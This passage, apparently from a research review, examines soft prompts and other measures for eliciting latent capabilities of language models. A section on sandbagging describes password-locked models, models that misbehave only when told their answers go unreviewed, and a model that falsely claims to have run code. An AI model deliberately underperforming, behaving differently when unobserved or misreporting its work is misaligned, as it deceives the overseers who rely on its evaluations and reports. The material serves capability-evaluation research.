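The easiest task was to interrupt a passage of text and repeat one particular token forever. Without a soft prompt, the 410M model typically gave the right token a probability of a few in a billion. One trained vector raised this to about 85%, and four made the token practically certain. In the 70M model, one vector raised the probability to only about 16%. This fits Lester and colleagues' earlier finding with T5 that larger models need less prompting.

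The last column is a check that the method doesn't find improvements everywhere. The task was to predict text from the Pile, the collection on which Pythia was pretrained. Pretraining had already optimised the weights for this task, so a soft prompt should not improve on the model alone, and none did. The small rise from 2.64 to 2.66 probably comes from noisy or incomplete training. Nordby suggests that the same test could reveal a model that was predicting text less well than it could.

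Chess was at the other extreme. The model had to predict the moves of real games from the website Lichess, written like "e2e4". The 70M model kept improving up to about 512 vectors, and the 160M model was still improving slightly at 1,024. But even the best version struggled to produce legal moves. In one sample, the moves were almost correctly formatted but not valid, and many others turned into text that didn't look like chess, such as a mix of Japanese characters.

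Nordby concludes that these models probably have no real ability to play chess, and that the prompts used scattered parts of the network to imitate what a chess record looks like. Another possibility, raised in a footnote, is that the models have learned some chess but can't apply it in this notation. Either way, the prompts cut the 70M model's loss by two-thirds without getting it to play chess. A tester who wants to know whether a model can play should count legal moves or games won instead of using L.

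Soft prompts also moved a small chat model part of the way back to the plain text prediction it had done before chat tuning.

### What the number of vectors leaves out

Conditional distance is hard to interpret because vectors vary greatly in how much information they carry. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold 32,768 bits, enough to specify about 1,931 tokens. It also reports that a language model could reconstruct 1,568 tokens of text from a single trained vector. A distance of one can therefore mean that the model needed only a small hint or that it received several pages of material.

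The size of a vector also changes from model to model. In Pythia, each vector has 512 numbers at 70M parameters, 768 at 160M and 1,024 at 410M, so larger models may need fewer vectors partly because each one is bigger. For chess, this explains only some of the difference. The 70M model reached a loss of 1.01 with 256 vectors (131,072 numbers), while the 160M model reached the same loss with 64 vectors (49,152 numbers).

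The count is more complicated still for the chess and pathfinding prompts, because Nordby trained a small network to compute each vector instead of training the vectors directly. Each network computes its vector from facts about the example, such as the two players' ratings. In the 70M chess model, each network has about 66,000 trained numbers, although the model receives only 512 numbers per vector in any one game.

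Conditional distance also doesn't show whether a task needs a long prompt because it is hard for the model or because it takes a lot of specifying. Repeating nine tokens probably isn't much harder for a model than repeating one, since even small language models have circuits that continue a repeated pattern. But the phrase doesn't appear in the text, so the soft prompt has to supply it. With one vector, the 410M model produced the right words in a jumbled order. With 64 it repeated the phrase correctly, and the extra vectors seem to have specified the phrase rather than given the model the ability to repeat it.

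Saturation has a different weakness, because the loss also stops falling when the model can't do the task at all. In another of Nordby's tests, the model had to predict the token eight places ahead instead of the next one. For the 410M model, one vector cut the loss from 12.3 to 7.48, and another 63 vectors reduced it only to 7.10. By the saturation measure, this looks like an ability that is easy to draw out. But at a loss of 7.10, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of less than one in a thousand, and the sample outputs show no sign that it is predicting ahead. The vector may just have made common tokens more likely.

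The saturation point also depends on ε. Between 64 and 256 vectors, the 70M model's chess loss fell by about 0.0005 for each added vector. If ε were 0.001, chess would already count as saturated in that range, well before the 512 vectors that Nordby infers from the results.

### A longer prompt that does worse

More vectors sometimes gave worse results, as with Zhang and colleagues' 512-vector prompt. The 160M and 410M models both did better at pathfinding with 16 vectors than with 64. The 70M model repeated a nine-token phrase almost perfectly with 64 vectors (a loss of 0.005) but did much worse on a five-token phrase (0.32), which should have been easier.

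These oddities come from the training. Nordby used one learning rate for all runs, trained for between 512 and 4,096 steps depending on the task, and stopped most runs before they converged. The loss curves for repetition fluctuated, and many of the larger models' curves were still falling at the end. Longer prompts can also take longer to train, so stopping every prompt after the same number of steps puts the longer ones at a disadvantage.

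A measured distance is therefore only an upper limit. If a 16-vector prompt reaches the target, 16 vectors are enough, but if training finds no 4-vector prompt that does, one may still exist. The tests also used widely spaced lengths, so a true distance of 5 would be measured as 16. Comparing two models is riskier still, because one model's measured distance may be much further above its true distance than the other's.

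The measure may not separate easy tasks from one another either. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) trained prompts of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 vectors to sort text into categories and found no significant difference in performance among them, so all of those tasks would have a distance of about one. Zhang and colleagues' mathematics prompts give the measure more support, since two vectors recovered half of the teacher's gain and 32 recovered most of it.

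### Counting bits instead

A finer measure would count the information that training adds. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a model's performance gap on a task. A single soft prompt vector for Pythia-410M has 1,024 trained numbers, so counting vectors is coarse by comparison.

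Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting bits of useful information instead of trained numbers. Their measure adds up the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it, then subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

`EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)`

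Suppose the losses on four examples are 3, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 bits, and the trained model's average loss on new examples is 0.5 bits. The four losses add up to 6 bits. Subtracting 0.5 bits for each example leaves 4 bits, which is the amount training has absorbed that helps with new examples. If the labels are random, the loss on new examples is as high after training as before, so the result is about zero even if the model has memorised the training set.

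This measure suits the question of elicitation because it can show a large improvement coming from very little information. *Bits That Count*, which applies it to language models, finds that a few bits from a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance when training elicits an ability, but that the pattern is different when training teaches a new one. A low figure is evidence of elicitation only if performance also improves, since failed training absorbs few bits too.

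Donoway and colleagues describe the same format problem that Erkan and colleagues tackle. A model may absorb information quickly at first because it is learning how to format its answers, and more slowly later as it learns the subject. They recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, so that learning the format isn't mistaken for learning the subject.

The measure was designed for fine-tuning, but its formula uses only losses, so testers could also apply it to a soft prompt. The number of values in each vector would then no longer matter, but the result would still depend on training, because the same data can give different results with a different learning rate or stopping point. Donoway and colleagues accept this and advise keeping the training method fixed when comparing results.

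### Abilities hidden on purpose

A model can score below its ability because of an awkward format or a badly chosen prompt. It could also underperform systematically in tests and do better elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. To study sandbagging, they build models with a hidden ability and test which methods recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Testers can supply the password to confirm that the ability is still there and measure it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability fully without the password. It could also restore other abilities locked with different passwords.

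In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Because it sometimes improved the honest models too, restoring an ability was easier than telling whether a model had been hiding it.

Studies of this kind have mostly trained the model's weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely adopted approach, and uses LoRA as an alternative that needs less compute. Taylor and colleagues tried written prompts, fine-tuning and several ways of examining a model's internal vectors, but did not list soft prompts among their techniques. Soft prompts therefore seem largely untested on models built to hide an ability.

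Password-locked models would be a good first test, because the password's embeddings, placed where the password would go, are a soft prompt that is certain to unlock the model. If training failed to find a soft prompt that worked, the problem would have to be in the search. A model whose developers had tried to delete an ability from the weights would be a harder case. Fine-tuning might restore the ability, but there might be no input that draws it out.

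Gradients show which small change to a soft prompt's vectors would reduce the loss, but a series of small improvements can stop well short of the best prompt, as happened in Hsu and Lai's fully random networks. Nordby therefore goes too far in arguing that a model can't hide its workings from soft prompts, since gradient descent built the model and gradients can also be followed back to the input.

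Nordby has also suggested a contest that would test the argument. One side fine-tunes a model to suppress or hide a behaviour while keeping the model useful, and the other trains many soft prompts to bring the behaviour out. If no trained soft prompt can bring out the hidden behaviour but some other input still triggers it, soft prompts are a poor test for dangerous abilities. If large soft prompts always bring it out, after some adjustments to the training settings, testers have more reason to trust such prompts.

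The contest would need a control model that never had the behaviour. Otherwise, a soft prompt that taught the model the behaviour from its training examples would count as a win. Even many genuine wins would be evidence mainly about the ways of hiding behaviour that the contest included. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training.

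### Comparing a model with its controls

Recent work on hidden behaviours shows how such a comparison could work. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for behaviours that a model can produce but rarely does. They fine-tune it on blatant examples of the behaviour while updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters, then calculate

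`R = (behaviour score after training that fraction) / (behaviour score after training all of them)`

They expect a model that already has the behaviour to reach a high R with a small fraction of the weights. This is in effect a conditional distance measured in weights instead of input vectors.

One of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found this behaviour, but no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on each of the three behaviours. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

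They also built five pairs of smaller models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when told that nobody would review its answers, and the other never misbehaved. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to reveal which was which, but fine-tuning a limited share of the parameters worked. For most of the behaviours, the difference was clearest when between 3% and 10% of the parameters were trained. When too few were trained, neither model learned anything, and when all of them were trained, both learned the behaviour easily.

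The same could be true of soft prompts. Very short prompts may fail on every model and very long ones may succeed on every model, so only lengths in between would be informative. A distance of 16 vectors means little on its own, but it means more if a similar model without the ability needs 200, or if the same model needs 200 for an equally complicated behaviour that it has never shown.

Kane and colleagues don't establish how often their method misses a hidden behaviour or falsely detects one. They also had to know which behaviour to look for, because the method needs examples of it. Training a soft prompt on examples requires the same prior knowledge.

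### Why a success says more than a failure

When a soft prompt succeeds, testers know that the frozen model can do the task with those vectors in its input. That may be enough for a security assessment. Training such a prompt requires access to the model's weights and input embeddings, which users of an ordinary chat service don't have, but anyone can get it for a model whose weights are public.

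Other conclusions need more evidence. Testers need the controls described earlier to argue that the ability was already in the weights. They also need a written prompt that produces the ability if they want to argue that ordinary users might come across it. A higher score with a soft prompt doesn't show that a model was sandbagging, because training the prompt can also improve the scores of models that weren't.

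A failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or have it in a form that no input can reach. Training may have missed a good prompt because the learning rate was poor or there were too few steps. The training examples may also have been inadequate. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, which could be impossible to get if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing them. Soft prompts trained on demonstrations would have the same problem, and abilities beyond those of the demonstrators might be the most dangerous.

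Failing to draw out an ability is more informative if testers have measured how often their procedure misses abilities they know are there. They could train copies of the model to show certain abilities, similar in difficulty to the one in question, only when given a password, and then run the same soft prompt training on each copy. If the training recovered 19 of 20 locked abilities, a failure on the ability in question would be some evidence that the model lacks it, but it would be very little evidence if the training recovered only 8.

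They should also fine-tune the weights on the same examples. If fine-tuning succeeds with only a handful of examples where the soft prompt failed, the ability was probably easy to draw out and the soft prompt result was misleading. If both fail, the model is more likely to lack the ability, but the tests on medical images showed that this evidence isn't conclusive.

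## What does success say about where capabilities are stored?

When a soft prompt gets a frozen model to solve problems it used to fail, saying that the ability was already in the model can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the frozen weights do the computing, that the model had the complete ability before post-training, or that the ability sits in particular layers or circuits.

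| Claim | What a successful soft prompt shows | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen weights carry out the computation | That it is true | Nothing |
| The ability was complete before post-training | Only that it could be true | Controls for what the prompt added, and a student with no post-training |
| The ability sits in particular layers or circuits | Very little | Experiments that disable or replace those parts |

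The claim about computation is true by construction, because training changed only the input vectors. It is also weak, since it holds even for Hsu and Lai's random networks, where the weights did all the computing but the prompt contained the answers.

A soft prompt's success gives almost no support to the claim about where a capability is stored, because the prompt enters at the bottom of the network and can affect every layer above. It could succeed in the same way whether the capability was in one layer or spread over all of them. In the masking tests on the mathematics prompt, the answer's tokens drew on the prompt mainly in early layers, but the computation that followed could have happened in any of the layers above.

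That leaves the claim about timing, which depends on how much the prompt added and on what training the model had already had.

### What fits in 1.5 megabytes

Zhang and colleagues trained a mathematics prompt of 737,280 numbers for GPT-OSS-Swallow. At 16 bits each, a common precision for model weights, these numbers hold at most about 1.5 MB, while the model's 20 billion frozen weights take up about 40 GB.

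The prompt's small size suggests that it mainly elicits capabilities already stored in the frozen weights. The researchers trained it on 28,946 of the expert's answers, and it has room for only about 51 bytes per answer, less than a line of text, so it can't have stored the solutions word for word. It also can't contain everything that solving a competition problem requires, such as English, notation, arithmetic and algebra, so the frozen weights must provide nearly all of that.

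But the prompt only had to supply what the model lacked, which could be little. If a model knew all the mathematics it needed except one technique, a few hundred bytes might be enough to describe it. A small prompt could also most easily encode methods that recur across thousands of the expert's answers. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that the length of a prompt doesn't measure the information in the RL update.

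Even the two-vector prompt, which recovered about half of the expert's gain, could hold up to 11.5 kilobytes, enough for several pages of instructions.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn the size argument into a general measure. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

`C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when given θ`

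The program's length includes any prompt, training data or adapter weights that it uses, but not standard software libraries. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit on it.

Researchers tested three pretrained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. They also searched for programs that would work with random weights. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3, their best score was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained ones. Almost everything needed for the higher score therefore came from pretraining, although some of the improvement over the unadapted models may come from changes in answer format.

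They did not test soft prompts, but the GPT-OSS prompt would count as a program of about 12 million bits. That is fairly long by their standards, and much shorter programs might work as well.

### Learning to reason with 13 numbers

Small changes to a model's weights can also produce large gains. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a version of LoRA called TinyLoRA that can train as few as one number. It changes each chosen weight matrix W to

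`W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ`

U, Σ and V describe the few directions in which W already acts most strongly, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training sets only the numbers v, which many matrices can share.

Training 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to fit every word of the example solutions, including details that don't matter, while RL mainly has to learn what separates right answers from wrong ones. The reward carries at most one bit for each answer the model tries. On GSM8K, they used 7,500 problems, four answers per problem and three passes through the data, for a total of at most 90,000 bits of reward, or about 11 kilobytes.

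Twenty-six bytes are too few to store what a course in arithmetic teaches. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers.

The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates the change in reasoning. In another test with different settings, the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised that only to 91.8%. Much of the larger gain may have come from fixing how the model presented its answers. The harder tests are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 for full fine-tuning. The researchers took the 40.3 and 55.2 from an earlier study, so differences in testing could have affected the comparison.

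Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Qwen may have needed fewer because it had seen similar problems in pretraining, which would leave RL less to add. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, so other subjects may need larger changes.

TinyLoRA changes the network's computation, which a soft prompt does not, but it adds far less information than a soft prompt can hold, so the two provide complementary evidence. If some RL gains need only a few dozen bytes, a soft prompt could reproduce them using very little of its capacity. Zhang and colleagues trained their prompts on written answers, as in SFT, so much of the information in the vectors may reflect the expert's habits of wording.

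### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

Full fine-tuning with RL often changes only some of a model's weights, even though it can change all of them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had stayed the same, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT.

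Sparse changes can still be large, though. RL left 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion weights the same, but it changed the other 94 billion or so. The changes were spread across nearly all layers, and in each weight matrix they had almost the maximum possible rank, whereas a LoRA update has a low rank by design.

Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, one of the RL models in this study, is also one of the experts that Zhang and colleagues copied. RL changed 23% of its weights, roughly 1.6 billion numbers. A soft prompt with fewer than a million numbers raised the frozen student's mathematics score from 36.1 to 49.9, slightly above the expert's 49.6. A small soft prompt can therefore reproduce a change in behaviour that came from a large, scattered change in the weights.

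Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. In RL, a model usually trains on its own answers, which it was already likely to produce, so its weights don't have to change much. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while training on unfamiliar preference data left only 7.7% unchanged in one model. Training on answers that were already likely probably also makes RL experts easier for soft prompts to copy.

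Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that the usual 16-bit format can't record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. RL uses such small steps that most of them are lost when the weights are rounded. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) finds that the apparent sparsity largely disappears at higher precision. But rounding doesn't explain why the visible changes are consistently concentrated in certain parts of the network.

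The ability does not seem to depend on the particular weights that RL changes most. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained only a random 1% of the weights and matched or beat full RL on three models. Different random selections worked, even though they overlapped no more than chance would predict. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that RL changes different parts of the network in different models, while SFT changes models in more similar directions. Still, when Mukherjee and colleagues repeated RL with a different random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same in both runs, compared with 37% expected by chance.

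Training can therefore produce much the same gain by adjusting any of many different sets of weights, or the input alone. The part that training adjusts is weak evidence of where the ability is stored.

### Does post-training add abilities or select them?

In 2023, *LIMA*, by Zhou and colleagues, popularized the view that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on just 1,000 examples and got a strong assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely" in pretraining, while later training teaches it which style and format to use.

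Critics objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond 1,000 examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the program length needed depends on the target score. A few hundred bytes can produce most of the improvement, but the last few points may need far more. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.3 kilobytes hardly helped. On this account, post-training makes abilities much easier to reach, though the effect on GSM8K may be partly due to post-training data that included the benchmark's training questions.

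RL is a harder case than the *LIMA* examples, because it rewards success instead of showing the model what to write. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether RL lets models solve problems they previously couldn't, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will probably fail on the first try but has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256 tries.

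With one attempt, the RL models did better than their base models. But as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

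They checked whether the correct answers were lucky guesses. The base model gave at least one correct answer with valid reasoning on 24 of 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it solved. The pattern was similar in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They measured how much probability the base model assigns to the RL model's answers, averaged over the tokens, and found that it was at least as high as for many of the base model's own answers. But an average can hide a few decisive steps. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the base model takes once in 1,000 attempts. That step adds less than 0.01 to the average loss per token, but it makes the solution a thousand times less likely than if the model always took the step. The test also covered only two problems.

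Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. Zhang and colleagues' soft prompts also come from distillation, but each expert is an RL-trained version of its own student. High recovery is therefore consistent with two possibilities: the prompts copy RL's selection among solutions the student already had, or they transfer something new that RL added. Comparing the student, the expert and the prompted student over hundreds of attempts per problem would help distinguish these, but Zhang and colleagues report average scores.

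### The strongest replies

Several later papers attribute the limit to how researchers have applied RL, not to RL itself. *ProRL* (2025) argues that much longer training expands the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 when the problems follow a curriculum and a teacher provides guidance. This result is evidence against the claim that RL must narrow a model's abilities, but the teacher's guidance may supply some of what the model learns, as it does in distillation.

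*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded a base model for each correct step instead of only for the final answer, with rewards that grew as the model got further. The model's rate of exactly correct answers rose to over 90%. It combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference answers, so it wasn't simply copying them. But step-by-step rewards give the model much more information than a single reward at the end, so the training supplied some guidance about how to reach the answer.

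A calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 1,250 attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model completes the task in 67% of attempts. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it now usually completes a task that it almost never completed before. Whether this is a new ability depends on whether "ability" refers to the steps or to the whole task.

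This matters most for agents, whose tasks can take dozens of steps. Yue and colleagues didn't test such tasks, but they suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might be one way for RL to go beyond the base model. A soft prompt trained to copy an agent could therefore get the student to combine steps it can already produce into a sequence it would almost never complete without the prompt.

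### Training soft prompts by trial and error

Xu and colleagues, who trained their soft prompts by RL, didn't have an expert to copy. They also tried to prevent the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found. They used two prompts for each problem. One started from an instruction to set up equations and the other from an instruction to split the problem into cases. To keep the two prompts from becoming alike, the reward also depended on how easily a small classifier could tell from an answer which prompt had produced it:

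`reward = correctness + 0.01 × log(probability the classifier gives to the right prompt)`

The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, and the average is the share of all attempts that are correct.

| Model and measure | Frozen model | Starting instructions only | RL-trained soft prompts | Full RL |
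|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pass@4 | 49.6 | 50.2 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, average | 32.9 | 34.4 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, pass@4 | 52.0 | 51.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, average | 30.0 | 27.5 | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, pass@4 | 58.6 | 59.8 | 67.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, average | 33.7 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 65.3 |

On the two smaller models, the soft prompts matched full RL at solving a problem at least once in four attempts, but they were less reliable from one attempt to the next. The starting instructions made little difference by themselves, so the gains came from training the vectors. With more than four attempts, the prompted 4-billion-parameter model overtook full RL and stayed ahead of the frozen model without soft prompts. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't always narrow what a model can solve. The frozen weights could produce a wider range of solutions than the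 weights trained with full RL did, at least when the attempts were split between two different prompts.

Full RL may have underperformed here. It cut the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4 on another benchmark, AMC, from 54.1 to 16.8, which suggests that something went wrong in training or testing. On the largest model, where full RL worked well on both benchmarks, the soft prompts achieved only 23% of full RL's average gain on MATH-500.

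That is far below the 90% or more that Zhang and colleagues typically recovered when they copied experts. The models, prompt lengths and training settings were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that discovering a behaviour by training a soft prompt with RL is harder than training a soft prompt to reproduce one already found with full RL.

### What the copied experts can show

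Nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' students had some post-training before the experiment. In 16 of the 23 settings, the student's name shows that its developers had applied SFT or DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The other seven also appear to be post-trained. Some students were already strong. Nemotron-Cascade-8B, for instance, scored 85.3 in mathematics before the RL stage and 89.3 after.

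The results therefore concern what RL added to models that could already follow instructions and, in many cases, write long solutions. They can't show that the ability was complete after pretraining, because the students may have learned much of it in SFT. Developers often take SFT examples from stronger models, and Yue and colleagues found that training on such examples can extend what a model can solve.

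Soft prompts trained on base models give better evidence about pretraining. Xu and colleagues' two larger models were base models, and so was the small Qwen model on which Ma and colleagues' prompts did as well as full fine-tuning. Those gains can't depend on earlier SFT, although the prompts may have supplied some of what the models lacked.

RL also had to find the expert's behaviour before anyone could put it into a prompt. The vectors that make up the finished prompt were always a possible input to the student, but this alone is little evidence of where the capability was stored, since a safe's combination also exists before anyone finds it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure also leaves out the work of searching, because it counts only the length of the final program.

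To help show how much the expert contributed, the researchers could sample many attempts from the student, keep those that pass the automatic check, and train another prompt of the same length on them. If this prompt recovered as much of the gain as the one trained on the expert's answers, RL mostly selected from what the student could already write. If only the expert's answers worked, RL probably found solutions that the student almost never produced, even though the student's frozen weights could carry them out.
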